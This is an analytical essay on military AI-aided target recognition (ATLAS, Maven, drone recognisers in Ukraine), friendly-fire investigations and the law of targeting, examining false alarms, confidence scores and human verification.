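The Army's main claim for ATLAS is that a crew can engage three targets in the time it would normally take to engage one. The claim appears in the description of an Army video, *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (Thompson, 2020). At the demonstration, officials declined to tell C4ISRNET how much faster ATLAS was than an ordinary crew. The Army did not say how many crews it had timed, if any, or how many of the software's suggestions were false.

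Even if the figure is right, some of the saving must come from automatic aiming and ammunition selection. Breaking Defense's reporter thought the touchscreen would improve on current controls even without AI. To measure what the recogniser contributes, the Army would have to time crews who used the same touchscreen and automatic turret but found the targets themselves.

False alarms would reduce the saving. Suppose a crew needs 30 seconds for each target by hand, 10 seconds with ATLAS, and 5 seconds to dismiss a false target. With four false targets for every real one, the crew spends 10 + 4 × 5 = 30 seconds per real target, so ATLAS saves no time.

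### The 2022 exercise and what followed

In November 2022, the Army tried ATLAS on an Abrams tank. The U.S. Army's *Connectivity, data management drive future warfighting advantages* reports that the soldiers were from the 1st Battalion, 7th Cavalry Regiment, and were on manoeuvres at Fort Irwin, California. The five-week exercise included mock battles between units.

Photographs in The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* show the sensor on the turret, along with laser equipment that simulates shots and records hits. The Army could have used that equipment to compare how many enemies crews hit, and how often they fired at their own side, with and without ATLAS. DVIDS's *Project Convergence 2022* (2023), a caption from the US military's media service, reports only that ATLAS demonstrated a wide range of capabilities and that engineers collected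 soldiers' feedback.

In 2020, officials expected a decision on the project's future soon after a live-fire test. Almost five years later, Mathew Wilson of the C5ISR Center said aided target recognition "has not yet been fielded" (Lafontaine, 2025, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*).

The Army now plans to include aided target recognition in FALCONS, a new long-range thermal sensor for scouts. In February 2026, 13 soldiers tried manufacturers' early designs. According to DVIDS's *Soldiers Engage with Advanced Battlefield Sensor Prototypes*, they commented on the handgrips, buttons and menus. Nobody tested the recognition software at that stage.

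### Showing the score or hiding it behind a threshold

ATLAS operators apparently saw no confidence score, since neither Breaking Defense nor C4ISRNET mentions one in describing the screen. According to Snyder, the system takes a picture of anything it detects as a potential target and sends it to the soldier. This suggests that objects above some threshold appeared as close-ups and the rest did not appear. A later version could differ, since the engineers said in 2019 that the amount of detail on the display would depend on how good the algorithms became.

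The choice matters because a threshold discards information that the gunner could use. Suppose a recogniser with calibrated scores finds ten objects, five scoring 0.96 and five scoring 0.72, and the threshold is 0.7. On average, 8.4 of the ten are targets. If the display shows only the close-ups, all ten look equally certain. If it shows the scores, the gunner knows to look hardest at the second five, which contain on average 1.4 of the 1.6 false targets. Neither display shows a tank that scores 0.69, unless the display with scores also has a lower threshold.

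Without confidence scores, the same threshold has to serve for both searching and firing, although searching needs a much lower one. A threshold low enough for searching can fill the screen with false alarms, and one high enough for firing would hide tanks that the gunner could have confirmed by looking. The engineer who sets the threshold, perhaps years before the battle, also decides how to weigh a missed tank against a wrong shot.

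There are also good reasons to leave out the confidence score. A gunner has only seconds to read it, and it may be badly wrong in new conditions. Without it, he has more reason to look through the sight and judge for himself. These reasons are strongest when nobody has checked the scores where the crew will fight.

A display without a confidence score can still suggest certainty. If every object has the same red outline, one that barely passed the threshold looks as certain as one that scored 0.99. Paul Scharre, a military analyst and former Army Ranger, told Breaking Defense in 2019 that bright red crosshairs around an object, or training that put the machine's judgement above the soldier's, would probably make people shoot when they shouldn't. He expected yellow markings, combined with training that stressed soldiers' legal responsibility for mistakes, to make them more careful. This was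 his opinion rather than an experimental result.

### Ranking targets by confidence

A display can also use confidence scores to rank targets without showing the numbers. *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task* (Turner, 1995) describes how the US Air Force tried this on an F-16 fighter in 1993. The aircraft's thermal targeting camera had a view only 1.67 degrees wide, which aircrews compared to looking through a drinking straw. Engineers added a recogniser to help pilots find tanks and other vehicles on the ground.

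The comparison covered 29 flights of four passes each, two with the recogniser and two without. On the passes with the recogniser, it aimed at one target after another, starting with the one with the highest confidence rating. The pilot could launch a simulated missile at each target or tell the system to disregard it. The researchers counted right and wrong targets and simulated launches, and measured the distance to the target and the pilot's workload.

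The Defense Department classified the results. Turner writes that the flights produced only trends, because they were too few and other experiments needed the same flying time. The recogniser seemed to do best at long range, where pilots did worst. The pilots had instructions to follow its recommendations exactly, so the trial could show how quickly a pilot and recogniser attacked targets together, but not whether the pilot would have noticed a wrong recommendation.

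The Air Force later tested three recognisers in a laboratory on video from these flights. The recognisers' confidence ratings measured how closely an object's thermal pattern matched stored examples, so they were not probabilities. Such ratings can still rank objects usefully, but the highest-rated object in a field with no targets might be a warm rock.

In 2020, the Army planned to add software to the ATLAS touchscreen that would rank targets by how dangerous they were. The object at the top could then have a low confidence score, and a crew used to a ranking by confidence could easily assume it had a high one.

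### Training on the wrecks used in the test

In 2025, the Army's 4th Infantry Division tried aided recognition in an artillery exercise called Ivy Sting 2. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told reporters that his soldiers had spent the previous week training the software to recognise wrecked vehicles used as targets on the range. When the software labelled a wreck as a tank, it started a request for artillery fire. ExecutiveGov's *Army Deploys AI to Identify Tanks in Next-Gen C2 Prototype Experiments* reports that the software performed well on single targets, and that later exercises would test several at once. Ellis did not give the number of attempts, errors or false alarms, or name the type of camera.

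The exercise was a useful test of whether the software's label could travel through the command network and produce a fire mission. It was a very easy test of recognition, because the software had just learned from the same wrecks in the same place. Wrecks also lack a warm engine and warm tracks, and crews in battle should usually leave them alone. Software that has learned to call wrecks tanks might lead crews to waste ammunition on them.

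### A recogniser trained on simulated images

BAE Systems announced in December 2025 that it would test its own target-recognition software aboard two armoured vehicles, the Bradley and the AMPV, at Army exercises starting in January 2026. Most earlier military images used to train such software were taken from above by drones and satellites, but a Bradley's crew sees other vehicles from the side. BAE therefore trained its software on side views from a battlefield simulator.

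In Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025), BAE's Don Widener claimed that in tests, a soldier working with the machine "always wins" against soldiers without it. He gave no figures, and BAE had no Army contract for the recogniser but hoped to get one. His claim conflicts with the laboratory experiments in which false alarms made people miss more tanks than they did without the aid. A fair test on the Bradley would have to count false alarms in real terrain, since simulated backgrounds have predicted them poorly.

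### Drones and weapon stations

The C5ISR Center has moved much of its recent work to small drones. At an exercise at Fort Irwin in 2025, a drone launched itself, searched an area and sent the targets it detected to soldiers' handheld devices. Lafontaine quotes a squad leader who called it a game changer, and Wilson, who leads the programme, said automatic detection was very popular with the soldiers. Neither said how many detections were correct.

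In October 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that the centre had adapted the software for new missions with an operational unit. The centre planned a flight test at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, and was pairing the recogniser with software that coordinates groups of drones. The Army trains the models on images from varied environments so that they can find hidden or camouflaged targets in poor conditions, but it has published no results showing how well they perform.

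The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies in May 2026 for aided recognition on the remotely operated gun mounts of military vehicles. The first targets are drones weighing up to 55 pounds (25 kg), followed by vehicles and people. Military Times reports that the system must detect drones more than 600 metres away and engage them at 100 metres or more. It must also handle speeds of at least 30 metres per second and keep a human in the loop.

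A drone at that speed flies from 600 metres to 100 metres in about 17 seconds. In that time the software has to detect it, the operator has to check that it is not a bird or a friendly drone, and the gun has to fire. The requirements Military Times lists include no limit on false alarms and nothing about confidence scores. A system that meets the range and speed requirements could pass even if it often mistakes birds for drones, unless the testers also count those mistakes.

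### Soldiers compared with Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. In its first trial, analysts in the Middle East used the software on video from a small ScanEagle drone. UAS Vision reports that it correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after just over a week and several software updates. The developers measured accuracy in the same operation they were adjusting the software for, so it may not reach 80% elsewhere.

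The Army's 18th Airborne Corps later adopted a larger version, the Maven Smart System, which helps soldiers choose targets and send target information to weapons. In its first exercise, in 2020, the software searched satellite images and suggested a disused tank as a target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the test as a whole did not go especially well.

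In a comparison published in 2024, the corps' human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, and the Maven software about 60%. Maven's training images came largely from deserts, and it did worse in other surroundings. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book about Maven, mentions that the software had trouble with snow in Ukraine and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets.

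These figures can't be read as results for thermal cameras, because the soldiers in the 2020 exercise looked at satellite pictures and CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes a system that uses many kinds of sensor. A percentage of correct identifications also does not show how often the software marked something that was not a target.

Despite the gap, Maven could still help the analysts if its scores separate correct labels from incorrect ones. They could then accept the high-scoring labels and judge only the rest themselves, like the gunner in the earlier example. The published comparison did not test whether the scores separate the labels this way.

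Supporters of Maven more often cite its effect on staffing. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the corps needed 20 people for targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. This comparison doesn't measure how often the targets are right.

Agreement between people and software can also be mistaken for accuracy. At Dynamic Front, an exercise in Europe in early 2026 with nearly 2,000 American and almost 4,000 allied troops, soldiers tested a different AI system that combines many kinds of information. According to Dagens' *US Army says it is “drowning in data”, forcing shift to AI*, the Army wants the system to agree with analysts in up to 90–95% of cases. Agreement can rise because the software has improved or because the analysts have stopped checking. Analysts who approved every label from a system that was right 60% of the time would agree with it 100% of the time.

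### What exercises add to laboratory work

Exercises can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment, such as the ATLAS users losing their place. During an exercise, the camera shakes, the weather changes and the soldiers have other jobs to do. Exercises also test whether a label reaches the right weapon, and whether soldiers leave an aid on when they are free to turn it off.

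The same conditions make the results hard to explain. Snyder quotes John Graybeal, a psychologist at the C5ISR Center, who points out that field tests usually involve few soldiers and that a passing cloud can change the task from one soldier to the next. Under an Army test plan by Mezzacappa (2020), in *Human Data Collection for Machine Learning*, testers first measure how well soldiers do without an aid, use the results to decide how good the aid must be, and later test whether the finished aid helps.

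A developer's demonstration usually leaves out that comparison. The developer can choose the place, the targets and the weather, train the software on all three, and decide which results to publish. This need not be dishonest, since a demonstration is meant to show that a system can work. But crews need to know how often it fails, especially in situations missing from its training and against enemies who change their appearance or tactics. In *Human Agent Interactions for Intelligent Weapons Systems*, Tweedell (2022) of the Army Research Laboratory identifies these conditions as a weakness of aided recognition.

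Even an honest demonstration is often too small to show how reliable a recogniser is. One that misses 14% of targets still has about a 5% chance of finding 20 out of 20. Checking a confidence score takes even more targets, because only labels with scores near that value count. If labels with a score of 0.9 are really right 75% of the time, there is about a 9% chance that at least 18 of 20 will be right, which would look like perfect calibration. A score as wrong as the one Major General Simpson described would show up quickly, because only about five of the 20 labels would be right, but only if the testers recorded the scores and tried the recogniser somewhere its developers had not prepared it for.

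## Combat records and investigations of mistaken identification

Soldiers mistook friends for enemies in thermal sights long before recognition software reached the battlefield. Official investigations of two friendly-fire attacks, in 1991 and 2003, describe how a wrong identification got past several people who could have stopped it. The evidence on the recognition software now used on drones in Ukraine consists mostly of claims by manufacturers and officials, and a few outside accounts. None of this combat evidence compares a confidence score with what the target turned out to be.

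### The Apache attack of February 1991

At about 1 a.m. on 17 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a US Apache helicopter destroyed two American armoured vehicles just inside Iraq, killing two soldiers and wounding six. Investigators for the US Congress reconstructed the attack in GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1993), using interviews and recordings from three helicopters' sights. The helicopters had no aided target recognition, so the case shows what can go wrong when people identify thermal targets without such help.

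The American vehicles were lined up east to west, facing north. All day their gunners had reported hot spots in front of them. Their commander told the investigators that at long range the thermal sights showed only a shapeless blip of light. Camels and barrels had already caused false sightings. That evening one company fired a missile at what seemed to be three vehicles, then lost sight of them and did not know whether it had hit anything or whether the vehicles existed. Three Apaches took off to find them. On the way, the crews heard that there were two enemy vehicles and that the missile might have hit one.

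The Apache battalion's commander led the mission as gunner in the first helicopter. He found two hot spots side by side that looked like large personnel carriers, which matched what he had heard. Another gunner, when asked whether he could make them out, said they were just hot spots. The image therefore gave a rough type at best. Judging whether the vehicles were hostile depended on their location, because the ground commanders believed they had no vehicles north of the line.

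The Apache commander measured the vehicles' position with a laser, and the helicopter's computer stored the result in a list that also held the coordinates he had typed in for the search. The small screen did not distinguish typed coordinates from measured ones. He read out the wrong entry, which placed the vehicles about 2 kilometres in front of the American line, when they were at its north-eastern corner. He made the same mistake at least three times before he fired.

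Several checks could have exposed it:

- The ground commander confirmed that the coordinates were where his troops had fired the missile, and told the helicopters to attack. But the Apache commander had only read his own side's search coordinates back to him, so this agreement added no evidence.
- A second gunner measured the position himself and got a correct result, close to the American line. He concluded that his navigation system was faulty. He told the investigators that his commander and the ground commander had already agreed on the other position.
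- The third crew's measurement also placed the vehicles near the line. The recording from the lead helicopter includes the radio message, but the Apache commander said he had not heard it.
- The helicopter's own position, the range and the compass heading were available too. A target 4.8 kilometres away on a heading of 70 degrees, almost due east, is only about 1.6 kilometres farther north than the helicopter. The coordinates he read out were 3.8 kilometres farther north.

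The helicopters did carry one device that labelled threats, a radar warning receiver, which announced in a synthetic voice that enemy radar was tracking them. Tests two weeks earlier had shown that it misidentified the US Army's own ground radars as enemy ones, and the crews knew this. GAO could not establish whose radar the receiver detected that night and did not consider it a cause of the attack. But the Apache commander believed the warnings, and he chose not to send a helicopter closer to identify the vehicles because he feared anti-aircraft fire. A doubtful machine warning can therefore do harm by discouraging people from checking a target, even if nobody fires because of it.

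The commander had slept for less than three hours. On the recording, he says how hard it is to pull the trigger and, while the first missile is in the air, that he hopes the target is the enemy. He was both the gunner and the senior officer, so a subordinate who disagreed about the position had to challenge his own commander.

The same kind of check had worked 16 days earlier. Apache crews from the battalion found three vehicles that their warning receivers had linked to an enemy radar, and the vehicles seemed to fire at them. The ground commander said the position was about 300 metres from an American outpost, and the crews held their fire. That time he had the correct coordinates to compare with what he knew about his own troops.

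A recogniser might not have prevented the attack. One of the two vehicles was an M113, so the label "personnel carrier" would have been correct and matched what the crew expected. A score of 0.95 would then have been justified and could have removed the commander's last doubts. To show that the vehicles were not Iraqi, the software would have had to identify the other vehicle as a Bradley, which Iraq did not have, from more than 3 kilometres away.

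### A wrong label on a Patriot crew's screen

On 23 March 2003, local time, twelve years after the Apache case, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both men aboard. The Patriot system had labelled the aircraft incorrectly and the crew acted on that label, whereas in the Apache case a person misread a position that the instruments had measured correctly. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

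As the Tornado began its descent, the Patriot crew's screen showed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired under rules that allowed them to do so in self-defence.

The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for such missiles were too broad. They covered the many types found worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them. This resembles a recogniser whose threshold is too low for where it is used. The Ministry of Defence also reports that Patriot crews trained to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that this training did not focus on recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably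 have changed its label as the aircraft's path changed.

The missing reply was weaker evidence for the label than it seemed. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, simpler kind of query that all coalition aircraft used. If one friendly aircraft in 100 failed to reply, and 1,000 friendly aircraft flew past for every enemy missile, there would be ten silent friendly aircraft for every silent missile. The computer had already used the missing reply to choose its label, so anyone who treated the silence as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

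The battery had little other information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Cove, an Australian Army website, attributes the loss to several failures that compounded one another.

The Patriot's sensor was a radar, and its computer classified the aircraft by how it flew, so the case can't be used to estimate how often thermal recognisers make mistakes. But with either sensor, a person's approval is a weak check if that person sees little beyond the machine's label and the evidence behind it. A gunner with a thermal sight is better off than the Patriot crew if the image is clear enough to contradict the label, but is in much the same position if it shows only a hot spot.

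### What drones recognise in Ukraine

Small attack drones in Ukraine can gain onboard recognition from a module that is sometimes just a camera and a chip. A speaker at an event recorded in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* explained that such modules help operators recognise objects and lock on to a target. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), a drone that has locked on stores an image of the target and follows it even if it moves, so it can finish the attack after jamming has cut the radio link. Unlike recognition, locking on doesn't require the software to identify the object, so the drone can follow a tractor as well as a tank.

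Most of the impressive figures concern locking on and steering. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cites research by CSIS, a Washington institute, in which automatic guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. The founder of The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen similarly, from 20% to 80%. He called the results preliminary, and his company has a financial interest in them. None of these figures measures identification, because a drone that hits a decoy its pilot selected still counts as a success. If eight drones in ten hit what their pilots selected, and two of the eight hit decoys, the success rate is still 80%.

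CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds and 1 kilometre in 36, so the longer range gives an operator more time to check a label. The range is still short compared with the 1 to 5 kilometres in the US Army's test images, although a cheap drone carries a much smaller camera than an armoured vehicle does. These ranges aren't specific to thermal cameras, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the share of labels that were correct at each distance.

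In Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. This is one man's rough estimate, but it is more believable than most makers' figures because it makes his own product look worse. The estimate does not cover false alarms, which did people more harm than misses in Monfort and colleagues' experiment.

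Claims about decoys and camouflage are more optimistic. CSIS states that the software counters both, which is hard to reconcile with Matviyuk's estimate. CSIS also says the models need constant updates from the battlefield as the enemy adapts. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that, according to Ukraine's defence ministry, its system can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat. Combining these signs is sensible because a heater in a plywood tank copies the heat but not necessarily the shape or texture. But a distant vehicle fills only a few pixels, which show little texture, so the drone may be able to use texture only near the end of its flight. No known public test has counted how many decoys the software rejects, or how many real vehicles it rejects as decoys.

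Russian reports are no more reliable. In May 2026, a pro-war Russian channel claimed that Ukrainian drones were homing in on faces and on heat patterns stored in their memory. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Claims Ukraine Is Using AI Drones That Lock Onto Faces* notes that nobody had verified this. A Ukrainian channel suggested the footage might show an ordinary drone with a directional explosive charge. Video of a drone strike cannot show whether a person or a program chose the target.

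Official and commercial accounts agree that a person still makes that choice. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* states that more than 70 systems with AI and computer vision are in use and that a human operator makes the final decision on targets. Matviyuk said the same of his company's drones and gave protecting civilians as the reason. A strike described in CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* fits these statements. A reconnaissance drone found a vehicle, the unit's commander looked at it on a screen and ordered an attack, and a second drone flew about 20 kilometres to it. The radio link became unreliable but the lock held, and other drones confirmed the hit.

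In that sequence, the commander decided early, using another drone's picture. Once the link fails, an operator can no longer call off the attack if a closer view shows a decoy or a civilian car. The confirmation is therefore only as reliable as the image available when the commander decides, however accurately the drone flies afterwards.

Drone makers want to automate more. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, The Fourth Law's founder predicted that there could be thousands of automated interceptor drones by the end of 2026. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said that such a system did not exist yet, although some devices had parts of it.

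### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Many people blamed AI because the US military was using the Maven Smart System to prepare its targets. A preliminary military inquiry found the United States responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), but in October The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon was withholding the full findings. They are known mainly through officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* explains that an analyst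 had noticed changes in satellite images by 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to that database. Some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, while its maker, Palantir, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the strike to human error in maintaining the data. There is no published finding that software misread an image, so the strike is evidence about outdated records and overreliance on software, but not about image recognition or its confidence scores.

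### Why these cases don't give an error rate

Investigators usually start with a disaster and trace its causes. This helps explain how one mistake got past several checks, but it leaves out cases where a check worked or a shot at the wrong target missed. Two days before the fatal Apache attack, another gunner from the same battalion mistook a Bradley for an enemy vehicle in daylight and clear weather and fired a missile at it. The missile missed, apparently because he had selected the wrong sight to guide it. The division's commander did not hear of this until after the deaths, and the public knows about it largely because GAO was investigating the later attack.

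The number of correct identifications is just as uncertain. Apache pilots and commanders credited their helicopters with 278 tanks and about 900 other targets in the 1991 war, according to GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992). These claims cannot provide a meaningful error rate. Dividing the two American vehicles by the total gives a rate below 0.2%, but this counts only one known incident and leaves out every vehicle that the crews examined and decided not to attack. The crews may also have counted some wrecks and decoys as kills.

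Inquiries can also be incomplete or slow. The Army's investigation of the Apache attack did not consider the commander's lack of sleep. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1995) found that in another friendly-fire case from the same war, the Army had failed to gather evidence and overlooked many documents. After one British tank fired on another near Basra in 2003, killing two soldiers, the inquiry took 28 months, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. A recogniser might be updated many times in that period, so the findings could describe a version that no crew still used.

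Armies that have error figures rarely publish them. An enemy who knew which vehicles a recogniser missed, or at what range, could use that information to hide, and a company that sells the software has little reason to advertise its mistakes. In February 2024, an official of US Central Command said that computer vision had helped to find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties, called it the first such public statement about individual strikes. A count of wrong labels would have been more informative. Military Times cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified fewer than 30% of objects correctly in bad weather or poor visibility, but this figure does not show how many wrong labels led to an attack.

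Often nobody has the figures needed to check confidence scores in combat. An army would have to record every label with its score, including the labels the crew rejected, and then find out what each object really was. Recording the labels needs only storage space, but identifying the object is difficult when it is a burnt-out vehicle behind enemy lines or a hot spot that has moved away. The Americans knew exactly what the Apache had hit because the wrecks lay among their own troops.

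## What the law and military rules require of a person who acts on a score

The main legal texts require the person who decides on an attack to check the target as far as circumstances allow and to treat it as civilian in case of doubt. That person can use a confidence score as one piece of evidence, but none of the texts sets a score at which a soldier may fire.

### Verification and doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, contains the central rules. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances at the time. A drone crew watching a parked vehicle can therefore be expected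 to check more than a gunner under fire.

Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that contributes effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage. If there is doubt whether a normally civilian object, such as a house or a school, is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not. Under Article 50, a person also counts as a civilian in case of doubt.

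The United States has not ratified the protocol. Until 2023, the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 revision tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. This brings the American position closer to the treaty, but the word "indicates" does not specify how strong the information must be.

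### Whether doubt can be a percentage

Additional Protocol I of 1977 was written for commanders who pieced together sightings, radio reports and prisoners' statements, few of which came with a number. Courts have also avoided numerical thresholds. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded troops besieging Sarajevo, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether an attacker could reasonably believe, from the information he had, that the target was a combatant.

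Some scholars want a more definite standard. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), Adil Haque argues that soldiers need a minimum level of confidence before they may kill, however useful the attack would be. Geoffrey Corn proposed the same year that commanders borrow from the graded standards of evidence in American search-and-seizure law. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss prefer to let the required certainty vary with the context.

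The argument for expressing the required certainty as a number is that words hide disagreement. Two officers may both call themselves "reasonably certain" when one means 60% and the other 95%. If an army makes 1,000 attacks, each with a true probability of 0.9 that the target is correctly identified, about 100 will hit the wrong thing, and a commander who has to approve the 0.9 figure must confront those expected errors. Recognition software also needs a numerical threshold, which an engineer will choose if the lawyers do not.

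One objection to a fixed probability threshold is that people can come to treat it as permission to attack anything above it. Another is that a high probability may not rest on any evidence about the particular target. If 95% of the trucks on a road are military, someone who has never looked at a given truck can still call it military with a probability of 0.95. Article 57 requires the attacker to verify the target, and a statistic about the road does not meet that requirement if a closer look is feasible. Thresholds are therefore more useful for ruling out attacks than for permitting them, and an army could forbid firing below a certain probability without treating a higher one as sufficient.

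### A truck at night

Suppose a gunner's thermal sight shows a vehicle on a road at night, labelled "military truck, 0.85". The vehicle is 2 kilometres away and driving slowly, and nobody is shooting.

The label matters legally because an enemy army's truck is normally a military objective by its nature, while a civilian truck becomes one only through its location, purpose or use. But the score covers only the type of vehicle. Armies sell old trucks to farmers, and an army ambulance may have the same chassis as a supply truck. The ambulance is protected, but a red cross painted on its side may not show in a thermal image.

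The gunner next needs to know whether 0.85 is right for this road. If the recogniser was trained on equal numbers of military and civilian trucks, but only one truck in ten here is military, correcting for the base rate lowers the probability that this truck is military from 0.85 to about 0.39. The truck is therefore probably civilian, and firing on the label alone would be hard to defend.

More evidence can change this. If a drone saw the truck leave an ammunition depot, and military trucks are 20 times as likely as civilian ones to do so, the probability that the truck is military rises to about 0.93. The crew might also ask headquarters about friendly and humanitarian convoys, or wait until the truck is closer. With no immediate threat, these checks are probably all feasible, so the law requires the crew to make those that could settle the doubt. The crew must also consider whether the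 attack would cause excessive harm to nearby civilians, which the score does not measure.

If the truck stopped and men began firing a heavy weapon from it, that use would make the truck a military objective whether or not the label was correct. The crew could then act within seconds, and the score would be minor evidence at most.

A court would judge the crew by what they knew or could reasonably have found out, including about the software. A crew that had been told the scores were unreliable in this region could not reasonably rely on a score of 0.85. A commander who had test results showing this but withheld them from the crew might bear more of the blame than the gunner.

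### US Directive 3000.09

American weapons must also comply with the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive that binds the armed forces but is not a treaty or a statute. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. In a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the individual targets or a specific group of them. The software may find, identify and prioritise targets and point them out to the operator, so an armoured vehicle with aided target recognition counts as semi-autonomous.

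The operator has to choose particular vehicles. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. If a commander set the software to fire at every T-72 that scored above 0.9, the weapon would be autonomous, even though a person had chosen both the type and the threshold.

The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" didn't appear in the earlier policy either, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Most autonomous weapons, but not semi-autonomous ones, need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

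Aided systems still have to pass realistic tests, including tests against enemies who adapt. Their displays must be understandable to trained operators and give clear feedback on the system's status. The armed forces must also watch for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests. A recogniser moved from a desert to a snowy forest would seem to need retesting. But the directive does not require displaying a confidence score or checking its calibration. A display could meet the rules on clarity and still show a score of 0.9 for labels that are right a quarter of the time.

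The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. It may therefore cover a recogniser on a tank but not the same recogniser on an unarmed scout drone, even if the drone's label leads to an artillery strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that chooses targets and directs weapons should itself count as a weapon system. However, the definition it proposes covers software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so a recogniser that only advises might still fall outside it.

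The text may change soon. It was last updated in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to be public. Senator Ruben Gallego had asked the Pentagon how the update would prevent friendly fire, and listed targeting recommendations, along with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, as a possible cause (Gallego, 2026).

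Other guidance is moving towards more automation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes an unpublished targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, in which AI is expected to start actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

How closely developers follow the existing guidance is also uncertain. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials working on ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Without monitoring,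 an army is unlikely to notice when scores no longer match results.

### The Red Cross and the United Kingdom

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) discusses decision-support systems separately from autonomous weapons. It accepts that they can help people comply with the law, for example by bringing together information about civilians. But it holds that people must make the legal judgements themselves, with enough time to question an output and compare it with other sources. Under this approach, a gunner who could see only the label and the score would not have enough information to make those judgements.

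When the United Kingdom ratified Additional Protocol I in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information. It also declared that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. "Substantial" suggests that some doubt is acceptable, but again there is no figure for how much.

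The British military's rules on AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), cover AI throughout the armed forces, not just in weapons. They therefore apply to a recogniser on an unarmed drone, which the American directive does not cover. They also require defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI.

### Letting the score decide how many people check

Most of these rules assume that people check the software's output. In *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, written at the US Army War College, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff propose that the software's confidence should help decide how many checks a target gets. They expect a large war to produce thousands of targets a day, far more than analysts could inspect one by one, and a target can move or attack while it waits to be checked.

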